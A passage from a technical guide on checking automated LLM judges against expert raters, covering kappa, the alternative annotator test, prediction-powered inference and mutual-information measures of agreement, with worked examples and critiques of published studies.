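Each pair of experts then rates 68 of the same answers, which gives a margin of error of about 0.19 for a kappa like Table A's. That is too wide to rank the pairs but narrow enough to identify an expert who consistently disagrees with the other five. The paper should report each expert's acceptance rate and mean score, all 15 kappas, a confidence interval from a bootstrap over questions, and the result with each expert left out in turn.

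Step 5 is the easiest to skip. The Redpine study set minimum values for Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 and 0.667 in advance, and reported that agreement among its experts, at 0.53 and 0.49, fell below both. Without those thresholds, the study could easily have called the agreement "moderate". Its automated judges agreed with the experts more closely than the experts agreed with one another, but the paper describes this as alignment with "a noisy panel" and explicitly not as superiority to it.

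### Wording the claim

A claim should name the experts, the answers and the rubric. "Doctors find the chatbot's answers acceptable" covers far more doctors than any small panel can represent. A small panel could support the claim that "Three cardiologists from one hospital, working separately, each accepted at least 85 of 100 answers to questions sampled from the chatbot's logs in March." This is longer, but readers can see that it doesn't cover nurses, other hospitals or questions about diabetes.

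The wording should also make clear when only one expert judged an item. In the study of public information services, reviewers flagged sources 128 times, but only 40 of those flags were on answers that a second reviewer had seen, and two reviewers independently flagged a source on only six answers. The paper therefore reports that more than a third of the reviewed web answers cited a source that "*a reviewer* judged untrustworthy or irrelevant". Without the words "a reviewer judged", the claim would have been stronger than the study's evidence supported.

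## Checking an automated judge against experts

Because an expert panel can rate only a few hundred answers, developers often have experts rate a small sample, compare an automated judge's ratings with theirs, and let the judge rate the rest if it agrees with them well enough. The agreement required depends on how much the experts agree with one another. A judge–expert kappa of 0.60 is poor if the kappa among experts is 0.85, but good if it is 0.45.

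### Expert agreement as the baseline

With three experts, a full check has four steps:

1. Have the experts label the answers without seeing the judge's labels, and compute the agreement of each pair.
2. Compute the same coefficient between the judge and each expert, on the same answers.
3. Leave out each expert in turn, and compare both that expert and the judge with the consensus of the others.
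4. Test whether the judge could replace an expert, using a threshold fixed in advance.

Many papers report agreement as macro-F1. F1 measures agreement on a single label and is calculated the same way as the separate figures for acceptances and rejections in Tables A and B. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all labels, which is 0.80 for Table A and 0.44 for Table B.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the medical benchmark HealthBench, shows why the third step is necessary. Its two physicians had a macro-F1 of 0.756 with each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 with the final labels after adjudication. A judge that scored 0.80 against the final labels would look better than a physician if compared with the first figure, and worse if compared with the other two. The first comparison is unfair because the judge is scored against adjudicated labels, while each physician is scored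 against one fallible colleague. The second favors the physicians because their own labels helped determine the final ones. Leaving out one expert at a time avoids both problems.

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians and an automated judge each decided which rubric criteria 159 answers met. The reference for each physician was the shared verdict of the other two, or a fourth physician's verdict where those two disagreed. The rule for accepting the judge is lenient. The judge passes if its macro-F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. With three physicians, a judge can reach the lower quartile while scoring below two of them. The second condition is easier to meet with a smaller sample, because the interval is wider.

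In most recent benchmarks that report both figures, the judge falls slightly below the experts. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), for example, compared percentage scores on business assignments.

| Study | Measure | Expert with expert | Judge with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Same preference between two pieces of work | 71% | 66% |
| *MKA* | Same verdict on a criterion | 99.8% | 96.2% |
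| *JHealthBench-L*, on 52 cases from HealthBench | Macro-F1 | 0.728 | 0.667–0.674 |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within ten percentage points | 46.7% | 40% |

Reporting a judge's agreement with experts as a percentage of human agreement can make the gap between the two look smaller than it is. *MKA* describes its judge as matching 96.4% of human agreement, but the judge disagreed with experts on 3.8% of verdicts, about 19 times the 0.2% on which experts disagreed with one another. OpenAI, which built the *GDPval* grader, doesn't consider it a full substitute for experts.

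Asking experts whether they accept a judge's scores is a much weaker check than comparing those scores with the experts' own. In the business study, experts found 96% of the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable, but only 40% of the judge's scores were within ten points of theirs.

For HealthBench itself, OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as much as doctors agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas give its macro-F1 as 0.709, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians, depending on the theme. They suggest, correctly, that disagreement among physicians limits how high the judge can score. But it limits the physicians' scores too, so it can't explain why the judges in *JHealthBench-L* did worse than physicians on the same cases.

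### The alternative annotator test

None of these comparisons establishes how closely an automated judge must agree with experts to be acceptable. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for this with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 items that they have all labelled.

Suppose three experts and a judge have each marked the 100 patient answers as acceptable or not. The test starts by leaving out Expert 1. For each answer, the researcher counts how many of the other two experts gave the same verdict as the judge, and how many gave the same verdict as Expert 1. Whichever of the two matches more of the remaining experts wins that answer, and ties count for both. (For scores on a scale, the winner is whichever lies closer to the remaining experts' scores.)

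Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the judge does better on 10, Expert 1 does better on 18, and they tie on 72. The judge is then at least as good as Expert 1 on 82% of answers, and Expert 1 is at least as good as the judge on 90%, so Expert 1 has an advantage of 0.08.

The researcher next chooses a tolerance, epsilon, which is how large an advantage the expert may have before the judge counts as worse. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. A paired t-test then checks whether the data rule out an advantage of epsilon or more. The p-value here is about 0.012 with an epsilon of 0.2 and about 0.35 with an epsilon of 0.1.

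The researcher repeats this for each expert and corrects the p-values for multiple testing. With three experts, a p-value of 0.012 wouldn't remain significant after the correction if only one expert had it, but it would if all three did. The winning rate is the share of experts for whom the result is still significant. The judge passes if this rate is at least 0.5, which means at least two of the three experts.

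If the other two experts gave the same result as Expert 1, the judge would pass with a winning rate of 100%, even though every expert matched the panel more often than the judge did. The test allows this by design, because epsilon is meant to reflect that a judge is cheaper than a person. But "the judge won against all three experts" is easy to misread, and the recommended values are most lenient when the judge replaces experts, where errors are often most serious. A developer could instead set epsilon according to how much worse than a doctor the judge can be before its mistakes would change a decision.

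The choice of epsilon largely determines whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Nearly all passed when epsilon was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. At the recommended values, and with no worked examples in the prompt, no model passed on two of the three datasets with expert labels. The models date from 2024, so these failures are weak evidence about current judges.

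The test also works poorly with rare labels, as raw agreement does. Experts gave 89% of the summaries in SummEval a 5 for consistency. Mistral-v3, a small model, was the only one to pass on this scale, because it also gave mostly fives, while the other models gave them only about 30% of the time. Across SummEval's four scales, Mistral's correlation with the experts was 0.12. Calderon and colleagues count this result as a strength of their method, since it detects that Mistral used the consistency scale as the experts did. But a program that gave every summary a 5 would also have matched the experts on this scale, without ever finding an inconsistent summary. They also propose a version that gives more weight to rare labels, which seems better when the judge is meant to find bad answers.

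### The z-score criterion

Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, compare judges with the spread of human agreement. They had three annotators and 54 models score 1,994 answers against reference answers. Judges first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 did. For each of these, they averaged its kappas with the three annotators and computed

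z = (judge's mean kappa − mean human–human kappa) / standard deviation of the human–human kappas

A judge counts as "human-like" if its z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if its z is above 1. Twenty-three judges were human-like and four were super-consistent.

The test's weakness is that it divides by the standard deviation of the human kappas, which three annotators can give only a very rough estimate of. The test also becomes easier to pass when the human kappas are more spread out. If they are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge with a kappa of 0.785 has a z of −1.8 and fails. If they are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, a judge with a kappa of 0.70 has a z of −0.8 and counts as human-like.

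The published classification is also fragile because it depends on which human average is used as the baseline. *Judge's Verdict* gives the average human kappa as 0.801, but a judge with a kappa of 0.780 gets a z of −0.04, which implies a human average of about 0.78. The paper explains that the average varies with the judge in the group, but its formula uses only the human pairs. With 0.801 as the baseline and the spread implied by the other published scores, none of the four judges classed as super-consistent would have a z above 1. One of them has a kappa of 0.804, while GPT-4.5, at 0.806, is classed as human-like. Reporting the difference between the two mean kappas with a confidence interval would be more informative.

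### Higher agreement without better judgment

Some automated judges agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. A large part of this effect can come from noise in the experts' ratings, so it doesn't by itself show that the judge is better than an expert.

Suppose one expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.40, so 40% of their variance comes from a quality that all the experts perceive and the rest from independent errors. Two experts' ratings then correlate at 0.40. If an automated judge measures the same quality without error, its ratings correlate with one expert's at √0.40 = 0.63, because only the expert's ratings contain error. The average of three experts' ratings has a reliability of 0.67 by the Spearman-Brown formula, so the judge correlates with it at √0.67 = 0.82.

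In general, the correlation is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This lets us add a fourth expert, who is exactly as noisy as the first three:

| Rater | Correlation with one expert | Correlation with the mean of three |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth expert | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| A noiseless judge | 0.63 | 0.82 |

Papers often compare a judge's correlation with the panel average to the correlation between two experts. A judge no better than the fourth expert would seem to outperform the experts on this comparison, because its correlation would be 0.52 and theirs 0.40. A judge with a reliability of only 0.24 would match their 0.40.

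A judge that correlates at 0.63 with individual experts is less noisy than they are, but it may be consistently measuring the wrong thing. In the earlier example of an outdated guideline, 0.10 of the experts' 0.40 correlation came from a shared bias and only 0.30 from quality. A noiseless judge with the same bias would correlate with each expert at 0.63, while one that measured only quality would reach √0.30 = 0.55. The biased judge would therefore agree more closely with the experts. Its errors are also harder to remove because it repeats them on every answer, while the experts' independent errors tend to cancel out.

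*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* reports an evaluation by Redpine, a Swedish company, of its own search service for scientific papers. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, decided whether each answer stated, contradicted or failed to address each required claim, and three experts labelled a sample of the same claims. The mean kappa was 0.59 between the judge and an expert, compared with 0.48 between two experts. The judge also passed the alternative annotator test against all three experts, with an epsilon of 0.2.

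Kappa behaves much like a correlation when two labels are about equally common, so experts who agree with each other at 0.48 could agree with a noiseless judge at up to about 0.69. A kappa of 0.59 is therefore unsurprising for a fairly consistent judge. The Redpine study notes that the alternative annotator test gets easier as a panel disagrees more, and it rightly declines to call the judge adequate because the experts' agreement fell below its preset minimum. That agreement also varied by field, with an alpha of 0.75 for questions about sepsis and 0.20 for immunology.

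The answers came from Claude Opus 5, which has the same developer as the judge, and a judge may miss errors that it would make itself. Redpine partly checked this by using a second judge from another company, and the difference between the two search setups was almost the same.

The same arithmetic shows that a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, so expert–expert agreement isn't a ceiling, although both *MKA* and the Redpine study use that word. For *GDPval*, suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that experts make independent errors at the same rate. Experts who agree 71% of the time are right about 82% of the time, which is how often a perfect judge would agree with them. A judge that agrees with them 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time. The gap between judge and expert is therefore five points in agreement but about eight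 in accuracy. These numbers are rough because real comparisons can also end in ties.

A judge's agreement with experts can be higher than the experts' reported reliability should allow. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of a model for German tax law, three graders had an intraclass correlation of only 0.367 on 20 statements. On 59 statements, the judge's scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.718 with the averaged human scores. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. *SteuerLLM* concludes that the judge reliably captures the central tendency of expert opinion.

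The formula above gives a noiseless judge a correlation of about 0.80 with the average of three such graders. But a tau of 0.718 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.90 if scores are normally distributed. The two figures probably describe different material. The 59 statements may have included more that were clearly good or clearly bad, or the estimate from 20 statements may be too low. A study needs both figures from the same items to compare a judge with its experts.

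Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, object to this kind of evidence for a different reason. They had pairs of experts evaluate six models' answers to 413 business questions, then gave the same task to an automated judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro. On the rubric scores, the tau between rankings of the models was 0.35 for two experts, 0.48 for the judge and one expert, and 0.54 for the judge and the experts' average. But the judge exaggerated the differences between models, with average scores from 2.72 to 4.54 out of 5, compared with 3.04 to 4.14 for the experts. Arnal and colleagues argue that this wider spread inflates the correlation.

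A wider spread of scores can't explain this by itself, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores, which stretching doesn't change. More likely, the judge ranked the models more consistently from question to question than a single expert did, which is the noiseless-judge effect again.

Still, Arnal and colleagues may be right to distrust the judge. It could be rewarding the stronger models' polished style, whether or not they answered the question well. Comparing it with a fake judge that always ranks the six models in the same overall order, without reading the answers, would test this. If the fake judge did nearly as well, the real one would have shown little ability to evaluate individual answers. The exaggerated spread also matters in studies that use a pass mark, because the judge would fail more of the weaker models' answers than the experts would. Arnal and colleagues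 tested only one judge, so other judges may not exaggerate the spread.

### Items on which experts disagree

A single agreement figure mixes easy items with hard ones. If two experts disagree about whether an answer is acceptable, any third verdict, even a coin toss, must match one of them, so such items make a bad judge look better.

In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) separate items by how much humans agreed on them. In one test, five people and a Claude model labelled pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Overall, alpha was 0.70 among the humans and 0.72 between the model and the human majority. But on the 58% of pairs where all five people agreed, the model's alpha was only 0.83, compared with 1.00 for the humans. The researchers conclude that noisy labels create an illusion of human-level agreement.

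The comparison with 1.00 is too harsh on the model, because the items were chosen for having unanimous labels. A sixth person would sometimes disagree with those labels too. We can estimate a fairer comparison from the paper's percentages. If the first four people agree on a pair, the fifth also agrees about 92% of the time, and the model agrees with them about 88% of the time. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the figures are 91% for the fifth person and 80% for the model. The model is worse than a person on clear items in both datasets, but the difference in the first dataset is much smaller than it appears from the alphas.

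The choice of reference has a similar effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, mentions one judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on only 51%. Agreement with at least one expert becomes easier to reach as more experts join the panel.

A second problem arises when an item has more than one defensible rating. Researchers usually tell raters to pick one label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this a forced choice and contrasts it with a response set, in which raters mark every label they consider reasonable. A forced choice hides how sure the rater was, and people and models may settle the same doubt in opposite ways.

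Suppose 20 of the 100 patient answers are borderline, and everyone would call either verdict reasonable. When forced to choose, the experts reject all 20 out of caution. Judge X accepts all 20 and matches the experts on the other 80. Judge Y rejects the 20 but gets ten of the clear answers wrong. Judge Y agrees with the experts on 90% of the answers and Judge X on 80%, although only Judge Y made real mistakes.

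*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of this work, tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, a judge chosen by its agreement on forced choices performed 31% worse than one chosen with response sets. A small panel can address this with little extra work by letting experts mark "either" when both verdicts are defensible, as long as the instructions explain when to use it and the judge has the same option. The developer can then count clear mistakes separately from differences over borderline answers.

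### Altered inputs and repeated runs

In published results from medicine, automated judges agree fairly well with human experts on average. Only 10 of the 134 studies in the healthcare review reported a kappa between a judge and human experts that the reviewers could compare, with a median of 0.78 and a range from 0.59 to 0.88. Researchers whose judge did badly may also have been less likely to publish the figure.

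A judge's kappa can also vary with the kind of input. The healthcare review describes a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on ordinary concepts but 0.24 on concepts the researchers had deliberately altered. Part of such a drop can come from a change in how common each label is, but a drop this large is a reason not to assume that one validation covers every use. A developer could alter some of the 100 patient answers, for instance by changing a dose or removing a warning, and check whether the judge's verdicts change when the experts' do. This test doesn't cover models that learn to write what a judge rewards.

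A judge may rate the same input differently each time. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight models three times each with the same prompt and settings. When the models labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with an article, their agreement with themselves ranged from an alpha of 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two conversations, alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and Qwen 3 made the same choice in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

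The obvious solution is to turn off random sampling, so that the judge always gives the same rating. This makes it perfectly consistent but not more accurate. On the summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on the two labels:

| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
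| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Taking the majority rating from three runs helped every judge a little because it averages out some of the random error. Turning off sampling only makes the judge repeat one of its possible ratings, without averaging out the error.

Other judges are much more consistent. The Claude model that Elangovan and colleagues tested had an alpha of 0.97 with itself over 20 runs on SNLI, but only 0.63 with the human majority. Almost all of its disagreement with people was therefore systematic, so more runs wouldn't have reduced it. A developer should run the judge on the experts' sample at least three times and report its agreement with itself and with the experts, since more runs help when self-agreement is low, but correcting a consistent error requires a different prompt or judge.

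### Correcting a judge with a few expert labels

A judge doesn't have to match the experts to be useful. If the goal is to estimate how many of a model's answers are acceptable, a developer can measure the judge's error on a small sample and subtract it. This is the idea of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents it as an alternative to building better judges, since it accepts that judges are biased and corrects for the bias. In its simplest form:

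corrected estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (expert label − judge label) on the answers that both labelled

Suppose an automated judge rates 2,000 answers and accepts 80% of them. Experts label a random 100 of the 2,000 and accept 74, while the judge accepted 82 of the same 100. The judge's acceptance rate on this sample was eight points higher than the experts', so subtracting eight points from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 72%.

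The improvement over the experts' labels alone depends on how often the judge is wrong about individual answers. If the judge accepted 12 answers the experts rejected and rejected four they accepted, the corrected estimate would have a 95% margin of error of 7.9 points, compared with 8.6 for the 100 expert labels alone. The 2,000 judge ratings would add only as much precision as about 19 more expert labels. With a better judge, which wrongly accepted four answers and wrongly rejected one, the margin would fall to 4.7 points. More judge ratings would barely help in either case, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 100 expert labels to measure the judge's error.

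The Redpine study used this method to compare answers written with and without its search service. Across all 179 questions, answers written with the service covered 10.0 percentage points more of the required claims according to the judge, with an interval from 5.8 to 14.2. That interval assumes the judge's verdicts are correct. The corrected estimate is the 15.5 points mentioned earlier, but its interval includes zero, so based on the expert labels, the service could have made no difference.

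Even the direction of the correction is uncertain. On the 22 questions that all three experts labelled, the gain was 29.9 points by the judge's labels and 24.9 by the experts', so the judge overstated it by five points. Applying the simple formula to these 22 questions would lower the estimate for all 179 from 10.0 to 5.0. Redpine also used questions that only one expert had labelled and weighted everything to match the full set, which raised the estimate to 15.5. This weighting is reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on very few questions. The judge rated the two answers equal on 88 of the 179 questions, and the experts labelled only two of those 88, so each of the two carries about a quarter of the total weight.

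Prediction-powered inference uses expert labels to correct estimates based on the automated judge's ratings, so the corrected estimate keeps any bias the experts share. The usual confidence interval assumes a fixed set of experts and leaves out the variation that would come from choosing different ones. Guerdan and colleagues add that forcing raters to choose a single option can distort the human labels on which the correction depends.

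A developer who uses the method should have experts label a good number of the answers that the judge accepted, as well as those it flagged. The judge's most dangerous mistakes are the bad answers it accepted, and experts can only correct for those if they see some of them.

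## Comparing kappa with mutual information on the same ratings

Kappa counts two labels as agreement only if they are the same. Mutual information measures how well one rater's label predicts the other's, whether or not the labels match. If Expert 2 accepts exactly the answers that Expert 1 rejects, the two never agree, but anyone who knows one verdict also knows the other.

### Shannon and total-variation mutual information

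Both kinds of mutual information use the same table of counts as kappa. Let p_ij be the share of items to which Rater 1 gave label i and Rater 2 gave label j. Let a_i and b_j be the raters' base rates for those labels. If the raters labelled independently, each cell would hold a_i × b_j. Mutual information measures how far the actual table is from that independent one:

Shannon mutual information = sum over all cells of p_ij × log2(p_ij / (a_i × b_j))

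Total-variation mutual information = half the sum over all cells of |p_ij − a_i × b_j|

Shannon mutual information is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits. Empty cells add nothing to the total. The total-variation version is the share of items that would have to move to another cell of the table to make the ratings independent.

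In Table A, where the experts agreed on 80 answers and each accepted half, independent experts would have 25 answers in each cell. The actual counts are 40 and 10, so every cell is off by 15:

Total variation: ½ × 4 × 0.15 = 0.30

Shannon: 2 × 0.4 × log2(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.25) = 0.278 bits

Each expert's verdict carries one bit of uncertainty here, so knowing one verdict removes about 28% of the uncertainty about the other.

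In Table B, the experts also agreed on 80 answers but never on a rejection. If their ratings were independent, the expected counts would be 81, 9, 9 and 1. The actual counts are 80, 10, 10 and 0, so total-variation mutual information is only 0.02, and the Shannon version is 0.016 bits. Both measures, like kappa, differ between the two tables even though raw agreement is the same.

### The link to kappa

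Total-variation mutual information has a simple relationship to kappa that takes four steps to derive. The deviation of a cell is the difference p_ij − a_i × b_j.

1. The actual and independent tables both sum to 1, so the deviations sum to zero.
2. The deviations on the diagonal, where the labels match, sum to p_o − p_e, which equals kappa × (1 − p_e).
3. The deviations off the diagonal must therefore sum to the same amount with the opposite sign.
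4. The absolute values in each group add up to at least |p_o − p_e|. Adding the two groups and halving the total gives

total-variation mutual information ≥ |kappa| × (1 − p_e)

With two labels, the deviations in each row and each column also sum to zero, so all four have the same size, with one sign on the diagonal and the opposite sign off it. The two sides are therefore equal. The product is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 for Table A and 0.11 × 0.18 = 0.02 for Table B.

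Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, derive a bound half as strong in their Appendix F.1, because they keep only the diagonal cells and drop the rest. The same appendix has a formula for two equally common labels that already reaches the sharper value. It equates total-variation mutual information with half of Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Treating Expert 1 as the truth in Table A, J is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and half of that is 0.30. (The main text of the paper describes the bound the wrong way round, as a lower bound on kappa. It is an upper bound.)

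The equality means that, for binary labels, total-variation mutual information adds no information beyond kappa and the two raters' acceptance rates. The same is true of any other statistic computed from the two-by-two table, because those three numbers determine the proportion in every cell. *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) makes a similar connection between kappa and the correlation coefficient.

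Mutual information also loses the sign of the association, which matters more. If we swap one expert's labels in Table A, kappa falls from 0.60 to −0.60, while both kinds of mutual information stay the same.

The Shannon version also has a less intuitive scale. If kappa halves from 0.60 to 0.30 in a balanced table like Table A, Shannon mutual information falls by about three quarters, from 0.278 to 0.066 bits.

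### Three or more labels

With more than two labels, mutual information can detect a pattern of disagreement that kappa misses. Suppose two experts label each rejected answer by its main fault (wrong fact, missing warning or unclear wording) and use each label equally often. If Expert 2 always chooses the label after Expert 1's in that list, returning to the first after the last, then p_o is 0, p_e is 1/3 and kappa is −0.5. Shannon mutual information is log2(3) = 1.585 bits, the maximum for three labels and the same as if the experts had agreed on every answer. Total-variation mutual information is 0.67, twice the minimum that kappa implies.

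A partial swap is easier to misread. If Expert 2 reverses only the codes for missing warnings and unclear wording, the experts agree on a third of the answers and kappa is 0. A researcher who saw only kappa would probably conclude that the experts were guessing, even though mutual information is still 1.585 bits.

Mutual information can therefore detect consistent relabelling, but it can't distinguish agreement from systematic disagreement. It also can't show whether Expert 2 mixed up two codes, which is easy to fix, or understands the labels differently. Liu and colleagues make the general point that measures of association differ in what they count as a perfect relationship. Some count only a straight line, while others count any rule that determines one variable from the other.

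*Mutual Information as a Measure of Intercoder Agreement* (Klemens, 2012) gives an example in which two sets of ratings have the same kappa but different mutual information. In each set, two coders sort 12 observations into three categories and agree on eight. In the first, they agree on all six observations in category 1 but on only two of the other six. In the second, they agree on two thirds of each category. Kappa is 0.467 in both, but Shannon mutual information is 1.04 bits in the first and 0.42 in the second. The first is higher partly because the coders never confuse category 1 with another category, and partly because when one chooses category 2, the other usually chooses 3, and vice versa. Twelve observations are far too few to support a conclusion about real coders, but the difference would be worth investigating in a larger sample.

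On an ordered scale, a constant offset is also a form of relabelling. In Table D, the experts' coherence ratings have 0.305 bits of mutual information. If Expert 2 scores every answer one point lower, this value is unchanged, but kappa turns negative. Mutual information would also be unchanged if Expert 2 had swapped all the threes and fives, because it ignores the order of the scores. The consistency form of the intraclass correlation uses the order, so it is better for detecting an offset.

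### Small-sample bias

If two raters' labels are statistically independent, their true mutual information is zero, but the estimate from a sample is nearly always positive. This is because the observed counts rarely match the counts expected under independence exactly, and mutual information can't be negative. Kappa can be negative, so if we randomly shuffle one rater's labels many times, the positive and negative kappas average out to zero.

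For a table with r rows and c columns and N items, the average Shannon mutual information between independent raters is roughly

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N) nats

Multiplying the mutual information in nats by 2N gives the standard likelihood-ratio statistic for testing independence. If the ratings are independent, this statistic averages about (r − 1)(c − 1).

For two raters who score 50 items from 1 to 5, the formula gives 16/100 = 0.16 nats, or 0.23 bits. This is only approximate with so few items per cell, and the exact average is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, if both raters use all five scores equally often. Two people who scored the items without reading them would therefore seem to share as much information as the experts in Table A. Total-variation mutual information is also biased, and in this case it averages 0.22 out of a possible 0.80.

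With two labels and 100 answers, the bias is about 0.007 bits, which is negligible compared with the 0.278 bits in Table A but nearly half of the 0.016 bits in Table B. Two experts who each rejected ten answers at random would have no rejections in common about a third of the time, so Table B is weak evidence of any relationship between the experts' verdicts.

Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) note in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* that Shannon mutual information has no unbiased estimator for a finite sample, so no correction removes the bias completely. They study how to pay raters for honest labels when nobody knows the right answers. They define mutual information broadly as any measure that is zero for independent raters and can't increase when a rater relabels or adds noise. They prove that with two labels and three or fewer items, no useful measure of this kind has an unbiased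 estimator. With four or five items, only determinant mutual information and its rescaled versions have one.

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) introduced that measure, which uses the determinant of the table. With two labels, the determinant is p_11 × p_22 − p_12 × p_21, which is half of p_o − p_e, so this measure gives no information beyond kappa and the base rates either. The method in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) needs only three items for an unbiased estimate, but it relies on the assumption that the raters' labels are positively correlated.

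A mutual-information score used to pay raters must be unbiased, because a biased payment could reward them for something other than honesty. In a published study, estimating the bias is enough. To do this, the researcher shuffles one rater's labels among the items about 1,000 times, recomputes mutual information each time, and reports the average next to the score from the original labels.

### Normalised and chance-adjusted versions

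Shannon mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either rater's labels, which is the uncertainty about a label before seeing the other rater's. If two experts agree perfectly but reject only 1% of answers, their mutual information is 0.08 bits, although their kappa is 1. Normalised mutual information corrects for this by dividing by the smaller, the larger or the average of the two entropies. A paper should say which it used, because the three give different values when the raters' base rates differ.

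Normalising doesn't remove the small-sample bias. In the example with 50 items and five scores, independent raters would still average 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adjusted mutual information, which Vinh, Epps and Bailey developed for comparing ways of grouping data, handles this with a formula of the same form as kappa:

adjusted mutual information = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

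The expected value is the average over random shuffles that keep each rater's label counts. The adjusted score still doesn't distinguish agreement from disagreement, so a positive value can mean that the raters disagree more than chance would predict.

Klemens instead counts only the diagonal cells and divides by the average entropy. This index can be negative, but it doesn't always fall as agreement falls. It is −0.26 when the experts agree on 20% of answers (Table A with one expert's labels swapped) and 0 when two raters never agree.

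| Statistic | Table A | Table A, one expert's labels swapped | Table B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.11 |
| Total-variation mutual information | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Shannon mutual information, in bits | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| Normalised by the smaller entropy | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Adjusted mutual information | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Klemens' index | 0.54 | −0.26 | −0.03 |

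For competent raters, the choice between kappa and Klemens' index seldom matters. Klemens compared them on 336 sets of ratings from US Census Bureau interviews, and the index was typically about 0.05 below kappa. In simulations, the two detected small changes in agreement about equally well.

### Information Agreement

In *Beyond kappa*, Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti (2020) proposed replacing kappa in medical diagnosis with a measure they named Information Agreement, which is mutual information divided by the smaller of the two raters' entropies. They argue that kappa uses only the diagonal of the rating table, lacks a clear interpretation, and gives unreasonable results when one label is rare.

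The first argument has some force with three or more labels. With two, the diagonal deviations determine the others, so kappa omits only what it is designed to omit. The second argument is partly right. Information Agreement has a clear meaning, as the share of one rater's uncertainty that the other's labels remove. But kappa also has a clear meaning, as the share of the disagreements expected by chance that didn't occur.

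Casagrande and colleagues base most of their case on the third argument. They compare two pairs of raters who each label 10,000 subjects. The first pair agrees on 73.4% of subjects and the second on 99.3%, yet kappa is 0.50 for both. Information Agreement is 0.31 for the first pair and 0.65 for the second. They consider these values closer to common sense.

But 9,901 of the second pair's agreements are on the common label. One rater used the rare label 35 times and the other 97 times, and they agreed on it 33 times. Agreement on the rare label alone, calculated as for Tables A and B, is therefore 0.50. For the first pair, agreement is 0.73 on one label and 0.74 on the other. If the rare label is a disease, it is not at all clear that the second pair agrees better.

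Another of their comparisons suggests the opposite. Two pairs of raters each agree on 84% of 50 subjects, but one label is rare for the second pair. Kappa falls from 0.68 for the first pair to 0.25 for the second, and Information Agreement falls from 0.37 to 0.07, a proportionally larger drop. Casagrande and colleagues defend the 0.07 by pointing out that the raters mostly disagreed about the rare label, which is a good argument but also the standard defense of kappa.

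In *An information-oriented paradigm in evaluating accuracy and agreement in radiology* (2023), the same researchers go further and claim that Information Agreement avoids the biases that unbalanced tables cause in kappa. The earlier example of two experts who each judge 90% of good and bad answers correctly shows that it doesn't:

| Share of bad answers | Cohen's kappa | Information Agreement |
|---|---|---|
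| 50% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 2% | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Kappa falls to about a fifth of its original value, while Information Agreement falls to about an eighteenth.

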